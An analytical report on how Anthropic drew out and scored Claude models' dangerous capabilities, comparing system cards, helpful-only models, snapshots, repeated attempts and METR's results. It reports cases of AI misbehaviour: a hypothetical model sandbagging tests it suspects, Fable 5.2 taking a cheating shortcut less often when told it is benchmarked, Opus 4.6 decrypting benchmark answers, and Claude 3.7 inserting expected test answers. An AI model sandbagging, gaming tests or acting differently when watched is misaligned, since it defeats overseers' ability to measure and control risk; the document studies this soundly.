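The phrase "when available" leaves it unclear which biology tests used a helpful-only model. For Claude 3.7, Anthropic tested six snapshots: an early one with little fine-tuning, two helpful-only previews, two candidates for release and the final model. Because the helpful-only versions were previews, readers must partly infer what the final model could do without refusals.

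Anthropic ran its Claude 3.7 hacking tests on the production model and a helpful-only version. The Claude 4 passage on these tests does not mention helpful-only models. Anthropic instead monitored for refusals and found none that reduced performance. This is adequate for detecting outright refusals, but it could miss a model that complied but held something back, the problem Anthropic had raised about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hedged answers.

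Helpful-only models do not always score higher. The final Claude 4 models, which had safety training, did better than the helpful-only versions on one virology task. On another, Anthropic combined results from more than one version of Sonnet 4, using a helpful-only model for a part that the main model refused. The safest approach is to test both kinds of model and keep the better result.

Anthropic found that some snapshots were better at biology and others at hacking or autonomous work. For Claude 3.7, it gave the executives and the board the highest score that any version had achieved on each test, while the public card mostly contains results for the final model. For Claude 4, it gave them the scores from every snapshot. A published score can therefore be lower than the one Anthropic used to reach its verdict, and an outsider who finds a higher score may be finding only what Anthropic's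 leadership already knew.

Taking the highest score among the snapshots protects against a round of fine-tuning that damages one ability, which was a worry with Claude 3 Opus. A bad prompt or a missing tool can still lower the score, because it can affect every snapshot.

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so Anthropic did not repeat them for every version. It ran no new trial on the final Claude 3.7, but checked that the model's automated scores were within the range of the snapshot used in the earlier trials. For Sonnet 4, Anthropic admitted that its biology trial used an earlier snapshot that was "likely less capable". It planned further analysis and expected the difference to be too small to change its verdict, but did not quantify it.

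For Mythos 5.2, by contrast, METR tested an early version that "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model", according to a passage quoted by thezvi. Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026) reported that Anthropic had deliberately limited some research abilities during training to keep them at the level of Opus 5.5. A low score on tasks that test those abilities may therefore accurately measure the released model, even though Anthropic could have released a stronger one.

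### Attempts, time and tokens

Anthropic discloses the number of attempts fairly well. Claude 3.7 had 30 attempts on most hacking challenges and five on those that used the Incalmo harness. The trials with people also had clear time limits. Participants in the Claude 3.7 biology trial had 12 hours over two days to write their plans, and received no advice on how to use the tools.

The biggest omission from both cards is how many tokens a model could use on an autonomy or hacking task before the testers cut it off. Anthropic wrote only that it had tried different context and prompt lengths, so readers cannot judge whether Claude 3.7 failed tasks because it lacked the ability or because it reached the token limit.

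Anthropic varied how long Claude 3.7 could think on LAB-Bench. More thinking improved performance on only one of the four tasks, finding errors in laboratory protocols. This measurement is useful, but it would have been more useful on the long autonomous tasks.

The score also depends on when testers measure performance. In one Claude 3.7 exercise, the model had to make a training program run faster. In one run it reached a speedup of more than seven times, then broke its working code and left the program slower than it was at the start. Anthropic scored each run by its best speedup, so this run counted as a success, which it would not have if only the final code had been graded.

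Anthropic was less generous in the hacking tests with Incalmo. Claude 3.7 tended to stop too early, after extracting only part of the data. METR's 2024 guidelines suggest treating a failure like this as a possible success, because a reminder in the prompt or a check in the scaffold might fix it. Anthropic did not report how many runs ended this way or what happened when someone told the model to continue.

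The table compares what Anthropic published about each method, with the 2024 documents as a baseline. "Limit" marks a shortcoming that Anthropic itself acknowledged.

| Model | Tools and scaffold | Prompts | Removing refusals | Repeated attempts | Token limits | Snapshots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | Limit: "likely far from optimal" | Limit: "likely far from optimal" | Limit: further training, which Anthropic considered an inferior method | Disclosed: up to ten for autonomy, five for cyber | Disclosed: up to 200,000 tokens of context | Disclosed: several rounds during training |
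| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Disclosed. Limit: no search or bioinformatics tools on LAB-Bench | Disclosed | Disclosed: "when available" for biology, both versions for cyber. Not stated for autonomy | Disclosed | Thinking length varied on LAB-Bench. Otherwise not stated | Disclosed: six. Limit: no new trial with people on the final model |
| Claude Opus 4 | Disclosed. Limit: same as above on LAB-Bench | Disclosed. Limit: one AI research suite tuned for Claude 3.7 | Disclosed: "when available" for biology. Not stated for autonomy and cyber | Disclosed | Not stated | Disclosed: several |
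| Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed. Limit: same as above on LAB-Bench, and no test with Incalmo | Disclosed. Limit: same as Opus 4 | Same as Opus 4 | Disclosed | Not stated | Disclosed. Limit: trial with people used a "likely less capable" version |

### Models that rely on an earlier model's tests

Anthropic did not require a full round of elicitation for every model. According to its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation triggered comprehensive testing. Opus 4.1 came out three months after Opus 4 and met neither condition, but Anthropic ran automated tests anyway.

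Counting improvements in elicitation as a reason to test again is sensible, but the rule works only if the last full assessment used up-to-date methods. Some of the prompts for Opus 4 were already out of date when Anthropic tested it, so by August that testing was probably more than three months behind the best available methods. The 2024 forecast for Claude 3 Opus suggested that even three months can matter a lot.

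In 2026 Anthropic relied more on comparisons between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 describes that model as less capable than the larger Opus and Mythos models. This saves a lot of testing but, as with Sonnet 5.5, the conclusions depend on how well the stronger model was tested.

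### What happened to the estimates

In May 2024 Anthropic forecast how much more its models could do with better elicitation, but the elicitation passages for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 contain no such estimate. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic cited good elicitation as a reason to trust low scores, whereas in 2024 it had doubted its low scores because elicitation was poor. It reported that Opus 4 could not consistently carry out certain biology tasks "despite extensive elicitation with bio-specific tools". That may well be right, but "extensive" is hard to check without the number of hours spent or prompts tried.

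Several biology thresholds have the same problem. Anthropic defined them by what a "well-elicited model" would score, without defining the term.

For Claude 3.7, Anthropic described "multiple rounds of feedback" between its stress-testing team and the evaluators, in which each side challenged the other's assumptions. Unlike in 2024, it did not say whether they discussed elicitation.

The contrast with 2024 is smaller than it may seem, because the Claude 3 model card contained no numerical estimate either. The forecast appeared only in the separate May report. Between the Claude 3 card and the later ones, Anthropic moved from general doubts about its elicitation to doubts about particular tests. These are in some ways more useful than a general admission like "Our prompts could be better", because they give other researchers somewhere to start. For example, anyone with access to the AI research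 suite could rewrite its prompts for Opus 4 and see whether the score goes up.

Anthropic also released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It had not determined that the model had crossed the lower weapons threshold, but it could not rule out that further testing would show this. Those safeguards are worth more to the people they protect than an estimate of the shortfall would be. Anthropic took no such precaution for the higher thresholds, which it ruled out using the same elicitation methods.

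Sabotage tests, which examine whether a model could secretly undermine the people it works for, may provide the clearest counterexample. Anthropic reportedly described Claude Opus 4.6 as under-elicited on one of them, enough to weaken the result. If so, the company was still making the kind of admission in February 2026 that it made in 2024.

The elicitation appendix of Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage risk report makes an argument that needs no estimate. The appendix claims that Opus 4 was unreliable even where Anthropic had put the most effort into elicitation. A model that still makes frequent mistakes at the work its developer has tried hardest to improve is unlikely to be dependable at something nobody has practiced with it. This argument works better for sabotage than for other dangers, because a saboteur whose attempts often fail will probably get caught, whereas a hacker with an unreliable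 model can try again. The argument is also weaker for any skill that needs little practice to draw out.

### When the model suspects a test

A model can also score low because it suspects a test and holds back, even though it has the ability and everything it needs to show it. Researchers call the suspicion evaluation awareness and the deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Suppose a model notices that a server has no real customers and that the task looks like a hacking exam. It might infer that a high score would lead to closer monitoring or prevent its release, and submit an attack it knows will fail. The testers would record the same failure as if the model did not know how to attack the server. A more realistic test might fix this problem, but better tools would not.

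According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic wrote in its 2026 Risk Report that models could underperform on dangerous capability tests, either on human instructions or by their own choice. The company also thought that models might recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe. These possibilities are not evidence that such underperformance lowered any published Claude score.

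Evidence that models suspect they are being tested has grown quickly. In August 2025 Anthropic saw a slight increase in such suspicion with Opus 4.1, and only where the clues were obvious enough for a human to spot. Anthropic still found this concerning because it "might reduce the validity of our assessments". Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that by November 2026, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed such suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this made the models' behavior in real use harder to predict.

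Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for suspicion of being tested that the model did not put into words. In an automated audit of behavior, a judge connected signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behavior. In the elicitation passages, Anthropic likewise named a source of error without giving its size.

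An outside experiment did find that a model behaved differently when told about a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added one line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, comes from a single artificial environment, and doesn't show that the model would hide an ability.

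A model's awareness that it is being tested can also raise its score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6, while being tested on finding obscure information on the web, worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. So knowing that a model often recognizes tests is not enough to determine whether its published scores are too low or too high.

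When a newer model scores below an older one, as Opus 4 did on the AI research suite, either outdated prompts or sandbagging would explain it. Outdated prompts are the simpler explanation for Opus 4's score, since Anthropic knew it had tuned the prompts for another model. A higher score with rewritten prompts would not fully settle the cause, because the new prompts might also look less like a test and so give the model less reason to sandbag.

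## What comparisons inside the system cards show

Anthropic often publishes more than one score for the same test. It may report results for different versions of a model, both the average and the best result over many attempts, or a new score for an old model in a later card. Comparing these scores helps show how much the testing method matters, although usually more than one thing changes at once.

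### Helpful-only models can score lower

Testers use helpful-only models because refusals hide ability, so these models should score at least as high as the final ones. They did not always do so on two long virology tasks, in which a model works alone on designing genetic sequences and writing laboratory protocols. Anthropic treats a score below 50% as evidence that a model does not need ASL-3 safeguards and a score above 80% as evidence that it does. On the first task, the final versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored 83% and 55%, each on the best of five attempts. Anthropic noted that these versions had beaten the helpful-only ones but did not publish the helpful-only scores. Opus 4 was only three percentage points above the 80% threshold, so if testers had used just the helpful-only version, they might have placed the model between the two thresholds, where Anthropic asks for more evidence.

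On the second task, Sonnet 4 scored 0.635, but this figure combines the main model with a helpful-only version that did a part the main model refused. The overall score on these tasks is roughly the product of the scores on the two parts, so combining versions can raise it a lot. For example, if one version refuses the design part and scores 0.8 on protocols, and another scores 0.8 on design and 0.6 on protocols, they would get 0 and 0.48 separately but 0.64 together. The combined score is a sensible estimate of what an attacker who can get around refusals could achieve.

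Opus 4.1 scored 0.67 on the second virology task, compared with 0.72 for Opus 4, and the whole difference came from sequence design. In the *Claude 4 1 System Card*, the addendum from August 2025, Anthropic described lower scores like this one as "within expected performance fluctuations". A month later, in the card for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic instead attributed the lower score to not having used a helpful-only model for Opus 4.1 on that task. This is a clear admission of under-elicitation, but it appears only in a figure caption in that card.

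The helpful-only version of Sonnet 4.5, which lacks safety training, scored higher than the released model on two biology tests. One asked for DNA designs that would evade the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. The other was a set of short computational biology tasks, which Anthropic used to rule out the higher weapons threshold. Anthropic published the helpful-only results because they were higher. Using only the released model's results would have made the threshold look easier to rule out than it was, but Anthropic did not say by how much.

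### Why removing refusals can cost skill

Anthropic did not explain why its final Claude 4 models beat the helpful-only versions. One plausible reason is that it made the helpful-only versions partway through training, so they missed what the main models later learned about using tools or finishing long tasks. The version names for Claude 3.7 fit this explanation: Anthropic called the helpful-only previews V1 and V2 and the release candidates V3.1 and V3.3. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic trained the helpful-only version from the final snapshot, so it would not have missed any of that learning. This may be why it did better, although two tests are not much evidence.

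Training that removes refusals can also make a model perform worse. If the training examples are mostly short answers, for instance, the model may learn to answer briefly and then leave out steps when a task requires a long protocol. In 2024, Anthropic worried that its method of reducing refusals had harmed Claude 3 Opus in a similar way. Chance is another possible explanation, because the best of five attempts can vary quite a bit between sets of five.

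Helpful-only models, whose refusals Anthropic has supposedly removed, can also still refuse. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4 check 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its dangerous capability tests for refusals, deliberate errors and unhelpful answers. The two newest helpful-only snapshots often refused the DNA screening test, while earlier ones had refused less than 10% of the time on each of the test's tasks. Anthropic reasonably did not consider this a major problem, because the earlier snapshots did about as well as the newest two on other biology tests and the rule-out did not depend on this one.

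Anthropic also ran a more direct experiment on Opus 4.5. While the model answered LAB-Bench questions about laboratory protocols and molecular cloning, researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with refusing in some runs and with suspecting a test in others. Neither change significantly affected the scores. This is decent evidence that hidden reluctance wasn't lowering the LAB-Bench results. It is weaker evidence about the weapons tests, because LAB-Bench consists of ordinary biology questions that give a model little reason to hold back.

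For some dangers, the helpful-only model is the only source of evidence. In a 2026 test of whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign by itself, the fully trained model refused the tasks, so Anthropic relied on the helpful-only version. That version performed well below the level needed for an autonomous operation, but Anthropic had no second score to check whether removing the refusals had also made Opus 5 less skilled.

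### How much snapshots differ

The six snapshots of Claude 3.7 had different strengths, as did the snapshots of later models, but Anthropic has published few scores that show how large the differences were. It did so for a test in which the model must write and tune a program that learns to control a four-legged robot. A score of 1 matches the threshold Anthropic set from expert results. The final Sonnet 4 scored at most 0.35, while Anthropic reported that an earlier snapshot had scored at the threshold. The system card's summary of Sonnet 4's abilities uses the earlier snapshot's score, and the detailed results use the final model's.

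Outdated prompts are unlikely to explain this gap, because the snapshots came from the same model and Anthropic probably tested them in much the same way. Later training may have weakened the skill. Chance may also explain much of the gap, since both figures are the best of several runs.

Anthropic has become more cautious in choosing which snapshot's scores to publish. For Claude 3.7, it mostly published the final model's scores and gave higher scores from other snapshots only to its decision-makers. For Opus 4.5, it published the highest score from any snapshot on each automated biology test. This is a better policy for ruling out a dangerous capability, because the evidence is more convincing when even the model's best score is below the threshold. But it makes models harder to compare. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be above the true average, so a newer model can appear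 better just because Anthropic selected from more results. This could partly explain why Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher than Sonnet 4.5 on a set of questions about creative bioengineering (0.524 versus 0.488).

Anthropic also looked for abilities that disappeared during Opus 4.5's training. It ran each test 30 times on successive snapshots and flagged a test if an earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile score was higher than a later snapshot's 70th-percentile score. Some tests met this condition because the model had begun to refuse more, and Anthropic had helpful-only results for those. The only other tests that met it were two AI research tests that rewarded cheating.

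Comparing scores across snapshots is a useful check for sudden drops, including those that deliberate underperformance might cause. It would miss smaller declines, as well as a bad prompt that lowered every snapshot's score equally.

### What repeated attempts add

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p each time it tries, and each attempt is independent of the others. It fails a single attempt with probability 1 − p, so it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that it succeeds at least once is everything else:

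pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 10% success rate per attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10) and about a 96% chance in 30. Anthropic gave the Claude 4 models 30 attempts at each hacking challenge, so a success rate of only 2.3% per attempt would give a model an even chance of solving a challenge.

The formula overstates the benefit when attempts are not independent. If a model misreads the instructions in the same way every time, more attempts don't help. The formula also applies to only one task at a time, which matters for a test with both easy and hard questions.

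### Average or best on creative biology

Anthropic reported that counting the best of 30 answers instead of the average on the creative bioengineering test raised Opus 4's score from 0.45 to 0.81 and Sonnet 4's from 0.37 to 0.74. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, based the test's questions on harmless organisms to indicate a model's ability without revealing anything dangerous.

Assuming that each answer was either right or wrong, Opus 4 failed about a fifth of the questions in all 30 attempts. On the others it was right about 56% of the time (the overall average of 0.45 divided by 0.81). The questions must have varied greatly in difficulty for the model, because the formula predicts that with a 45% chance on every question, it would have answered practically all of them correctly at least once.

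Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which answer was right. Lucky guesses also raise the higher figure. A model with a 5% chance of guessing an answer correctly has a 79% chance of getting it right at least once in 30 attempts.

But the average may be too low, because an attacker does not need to recognize the right answer if the model gives it more often than any other. Taking the most common of 32 answers raised Claude 3 Opus's score on competition mathematics by almost 13 percentage points, without anyone having to check the answers. The same method could work on some of the biology questions, at least those with answers short enough to compare. Anthropic did not measure the score an attacker would get this way, but it would probably lie between 0.45 and 0.81.

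Anthropic's reason doesn't hold for tasks where answers are quick to check, such as making code run faster or repairing software that comes with tests. With a 10% success rate, a person needs ten attempts on average to succeed once. That takes less than an hour if each attempt is a change to a program that takes five minutes to test, but about seven months if each is a three-week laboratory experiment. Anthropic chose the more cautious measure for the virology tasks, where it used the best of five even though an attacker would have as much trouble checking answers as on the creative questions.

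Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.48 and scored 0.79 on its best of 30. Its average was slightly higher than Opus 4's, but its best score was slightly lower. These differences are well within the margin of error, but they fit a model that had become more consistent without learning to answer new questions. Opus 4.5 can't be compared in the same way because Anthropic published a single score for it and no best of 30.

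### One attempt or many on AI research tasks

In 2024, Anthropic counted an autonomy task as passed if Claude 3 Opus succeeded at least once in ten attempts. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman objected that the company now gave its models only one attempt at AI research tasks. He argued that allowing several attempts is closer to real use, where people can often retry or easily pick the best result. As an example, he cited Google DeepMind, whose score on its only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company later recalculated it with several attempts.

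Claude 3.7 made 20 attempts at a set of hard software problems and 30 at a task that involved removing near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic published the best run for several tasks in its first AI research suite, but for its second suite it published a single weighted average and did not give the number of attempts.

Stein-Perlman's criticism of how Anthropic used the results is stronger. An average over 30 attempts measures how likely the model is to succeed in a single attempt. On the duplicate-lines task, Anthropic set the warning threshold at success in 20% of trials, and Claude 3.7 fell below it with 4 successes in 30, or 13%. A model with that success rate has about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so Claude 3.7 would probably have passed the task under the 2024 rule.

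The scoring rule also mattered on a task that involved speeding up a program that trains a small language model. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic set the threshold at an average speedup of 4x, which matched an expert's solution. Opus 4 averaged 2.99x and Sonnet 4 averaged 1.88x, though Anthropic reported that both had individual runs above the threshold. Claude 3.7 had already achieved a speedup of more than 7x in one run on what appears to be the same task. Sonnet 4.5, released seven months after Claude 3.7, was the first model whose average crossed the threshold, at 5.5x. The best run seems a better measure of usefulness here, because an engineer can time each version of the program and keep the fastest, and by that measure Anthropic's models had passed much earlier.

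One fast program in 30 runs doesn't show that Claude 3.7 could do a researcher's job, which includes choosing what to work on and seeing a project through. But Stein-Perlman quotes in a footnote another reason Anthropic had given for its old rule, which is that a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will probably succeed far more often with a little more work. An occasional success suggests that the model has the ability and that better prompts or fine-tuning might make it reliable. This reason applies whether or not an attacker can check the answers, so it also counts against relying only on the average in the creative biology test.

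### When newer models score lower

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.355 and 0.365 on the second AI research suite, below Claude 3.7's 0.440. Anthropic suspected that they scored lower because the prompts had been optimized for Claude 3.7. A later result gives this some support. In September 2025, Anthropic listed Sonnet 4 at 0.403 on the suite without explaining the change. The model was the same, so either the testing had changed or the score varies by about that much between runs. If Claude 3.7 would still have scored 0.440, its lead over Sonnet 4 had shrunk by about half.

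Opus 4.1 scored 0.507 in the same card. Anthropic had not run this suite for Opus 4.1's release in August, when it described the model as an incremental improvement that performed much like Opus 4 on its other AI research tasks. The jump from Opus 4's 0.355 to 0.507 is hard to reconcile with that description. If Opus 4's score had risen by the same proportion as Sonnet 4's, it would have been about 0.39. Opus 4.1 may have been much better at these tasks, or Anthropic's new setup may have suited the Opus models especially well. Anthropic could settle this by running both models with the same prompts, but the September card has no new score for Opus 4.

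Comparing Anthropic's own figures for the same models shows that noise explains many of the other anomalies. In the kernel test, the model speeds up a small piece of heavily used code, and in the scaffold test it builds software that helps a weaker model play a text-based game or do a similar task.

| Test | Model | Earlier card | September 2025 card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI research suite 2 | Sonnet 4 | 0.365 (May) | 0.403 |
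| Kernel test, best speedup on the hard version | Opus 4 | 72.65× (May) | 48.92× |
| Kernel test, best speedup on the hard version | Opus 4.1 | 58.47× (August) | 66.86× |
| Robot test, best score | Opus 4 | 1.25 (May) | 0.769 |
| Robot test, best score | Opus 4.1 | 1.183 (August) | 1.005 |
| Scaffold test, best score | Opus 4 | 0.625 (May) | 0.675 |
| Scaffold test, best score | Opus 4.1 | 0.425 (August) | 0.475 |
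| Virology task 2 | Opus 4 | 0.72 (May) | 0.75 |

Opus 4.1 was behind Opus 4 on the kernel and robot tests in August and ahead of it on both in September. Rankings based on a single best run are very unstable. On the robot test, Anthropic reported that only one of Opus 4.1's 30 runs crossed the threshold, as with Opus 4. A model with a one-in-30 success rate has a 36% chance of failing all of another 30 runs. Opus 4 could easily cross the threshold in May and miss it in September even if neither its ability nor the quality of the testing had changed.

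On the scaffold test, Opus 4.1 was 0.2 behind Opus 4 in both cards, so noise is a less convincing explanation here. The gap could be a real regression, since the differences among snapshots suggest that further training can weaken one skill while improving others. It could equally be that the prompt suited the older model better.

Human graders also add noise. In the system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, each of those models beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Claude 3.7 did so on 18. Claude 3.7's own card gave its score as 17. The newer models trailed by one question, the same size as the unexplained difference between the two cards. Anthropic acknowledged that the grading was unreliable.

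An anomalous result can also come from a reporting error. The Claude 4 card showed the new models doing worse on one criterion of the DNA screening test, which Anthropic attributed to differences in how the models approached molecular biology. Three months later, Anthropic disclosed that the card had shown the scores for that criterion incorrectly, so the drop may never have existed. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic wrote that the model exceeded Sonnet 4.5's scores on both virology tasks, but it scored lower on the first (0.845 against 0.89) and higher only on the second (0.912 against 0.88).

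Sometimes the older score was too high. Anthropic used a scaffold that repeatedly asked the model whether it could do more to succeed. On two versions of the kernel test that restricted which changes were allowed, this often led recent models to break the rules, and the grader accepted the results. The repeated prompting therefore raised scores by encouraging cheating, without revealing more of the skill being tested. These were apparently the two AI research tests on which scores fell during Opus 4.5's training, so the decline may reflect better behavior.

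For the second AI research suite, under-elicitation still best explains why the Claude 4 models fell behind, because Anthropic identified a specific fault in the setup and Sonnet 4 later scored higher. A general loss of ability is less likely, at least for Opus 4, which did better than Claude 3.7 on most other AI research tasks. It is unclear how much of the gap was noise, because Anthropic published no margin of error for the suite. That omission matters more for models near the 0.6 threshold, such as Opus 4.5, which scored 0.604. It exceeded the threshold by 0.004, about a tenth of the unexplained change in Sonnet 4's score.

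## AI research tasks scored by Anthropic and by METR

All the scores compared so far come from Anthropic's own testers, so a weakness in their general approach could have lowered them all. A better comparison would have a second team test the same model on the same tasks. The closest example for Claude is RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR built. METR ran it on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, and Anthropic later ran part of it on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

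### How RE-Bench works

In each RE-Bench task, an agent (a model working in a scaffold) starts from a solution that leaves a lot of room for improvement and has to make it as good as it can. The tasks resemble work that would take a person two to eight hours. METR changes familiar problems so that a model can't pass by repeating a memorized solution. In the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, gave the example of building a masked language model, which fills in missing words, without division or exponentiation. The standard design needs both, so the agent has to think of substitutes and test whether they work.

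Anthropic used this task and three others. In one, the agent computes running totals quickly on a graphics processor. In another, it gets a language model to solve coding contest problems in Rust. In the third, it repairs a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words.

A score of 0 matches the solution the agent starts with, and a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. The scale between them is linear:

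score = (agent's result − starting result) / (expert's result − starting result)

Suppose the starting program solves 10% of the contest problems and the expert's program solves 20%. An agent whose program solves 13% scores 0.3, and one that beats the expert scores above 1.

Barnes also described about 44 days of work by human experts on the tasks, which METR used to plot how people's scores rose hour by hour. A score of 1 represents one good expert solution, and a typical expert with only a few hours could score well below that.

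### 0.21 or 0.51

In February 2025, Anthropic reported an average score of 0.2386 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and called this "well below human performance". In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman compared that score with two others. Anthropic had scored the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.21, but METR had earlier scored the same model at 0.51 on the same four tasks.

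The two testers' scores differ by 0.30, while the two models' scores in Anthropic's testing differ by 0.03, so changing the tester made about ten times as much difference as changing the model. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's numbers alone would have thought that both models were far from expert level, even though METR had already obtained a score more than twice as high from the older one.

The ratio of ten is uncertain, so the 0.30 is the number that needs explaining. Anthropic described the newer model's improvement as within the noise, so the true gap between the models could be zero, or large enough to make the ratio much smaller.

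Anthropic warned that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's because of differences in infrastructure, which it hoped to reduce in a future release. It had also modified the tasks. Stein-Perlman assumed the scores weren't comparable because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, acknowledged there might be an acceptable reason for this, and thought Anthropic should explain either way.

His assumption is reasonable, but infrastructure can change a score even when elicitation is the same. For example, the running-totals task rewards speed, and the same code may run twice as fast as the starting version on one graphics processor but only 1.5 times as fast on another. If a tester uses different hardware but keeps the expert's original result as the top of the scale, every agent's score shifts.

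### How much of the gap is scoring

How testers combine several runs could matter even more. Anthropic reported an average. Stein-Perlman did not specify how METR combined its runs, but METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes testing that model with a best-of-k scaffold, which makes several attempts and keeps the best. METR probably scored the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a similar way, since it published its report on that model just two weeks earlier.

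If Anthropic's figure is an average across runs and METR's is the best of eight, the scoring rule could produce the whole gap. Suppose a model scores 0 on 60% of its runs and 0.525 on the rest. Its average is 0.4 × 0.525 = 0.21, which is Anthropic's figure. The chance that all eight runs fail is 0.6^8, or about 1.7%, so the expected best of eight is 0.983 × 0.525, or about 0.52. That is almost exactly METR's figure, though the individual runs are no better.

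These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Anthropic's chart of the results covers only "non-failing trials", so some runs failed. Anthropic did not say whether the average of 0.2386 includes them.

It is therefore impossible to say how much of the 0.30 comes from better elicitation in each run; it could be nearly all or almost none. The two explanations also overlap, because a run may fail when a tool crashes or the agent submits its work in the wrong format. A better scaffold would prevent some of those failures and raise the average, while a best-of-k rule would only hide them. Anthropic and METR could settle most of this by publishing the score of every run and the time and tokens each run had, so that anyone could compare averages with averages.

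Even if the whole difference came from keeping the best run, Anthropic's figure would understate how useful the model is for tasks like these, because each task produces a numerical score and a researcher can easily pick the best result.

### METR's reports on the two Sonnets

According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR published its report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on January 31, 2025, together with its results for OpenAI's o1, and its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on April 4. It worked with the developers on both reports. METR accepts model access and free tokens for this work, but no payment.

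In the DeepSeek report, DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and worse than the upgraded one on METR's general autonomy tasks, which are separate from RE-Bench. METR found no significant evidence that DeepSeek-V3 was more capable of autonomous work than existing models.

METR called its evaluation of Claude 3.7 preliminary. PulseAugur's *METR finds Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows strong AI R&D capabilities*, an automated news summary, quotes the opening of the report, where METR wrote that it had "failed to find significant evidence for a dangerous level of autonomous capabilities" but that the model's AI research abilities were impressive. According to the summary, Claude 3.7 performed about as well as human experts on some RE-Bench tasks when it had enough time. It also did well on general autonomy tasks, but its confidence intervals overlapped with those of other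 models.

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had described the same model as well below human performance on part of the same benchmark. Both descriptions could be accurate. Anthropic compared Claude with one expert solution, worth a score of 1, while METR could compare it with people working under a time limit. METR's condition that the model have enough time could also cover very different approaches, since an agent can use extra hours to continue one attempt or to make new attempts and keep the best.

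A rough calculation fits this reading. If METR's methods had raised Claude 3.7's score by 0.30, as they did the older model's, it would have scored about 0.54, or about 0.58 if they had raised it in the same proportion. Both scores are well below 1 but perhaps close to what a good engineer achieves in a working day.

METR also saw Claude 3.7 engage in reward hacking, as Anthropic had, which means getting a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. In the Anthropic run where Claude 3.7 made a training program seven times faster and then broke it, the model tried to rescue its work by adding code that recognized the test and inserted the expected answers. A grader that checked only whether the tests passed would have accepted this. So a tester who gets a higher score than Anthropic has to show that the model got it by doing the task. This is more important with best-of-k,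 because a successful cheat is likely to be the highest-scoring run.

### Time horizons

Since March 2025 METR has summarized a model's autonomy with one number, its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model would complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

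METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long the successful ones take. For the rest it relies on estimates. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they include RE-Bench. METR then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts success from the task's length. If h is the 50% time horizon and t is the time an expert needs, the curve has the form

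p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the predicted chance is one half.

In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated new time horizons for some of the models. The table gives METR's figures for Claude in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original tasks | Enlarged tasks |
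| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 (38–132) | |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 (56–215) | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (59–252) | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

For comparison, METR's estimate for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the enlarged set is about 20 minutes.

Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were both ahead of Claude 3.7 on METR's tasks but behind it on Anthropic's second AI research suite. METR's ranking supports the view that outdated prompts lowered the new models' scores on Anthropic's suite, because a real decline in ability should probably have shown up in METR's tests too. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's ranking was wrong, since the tasks differ and the intervals overlap.

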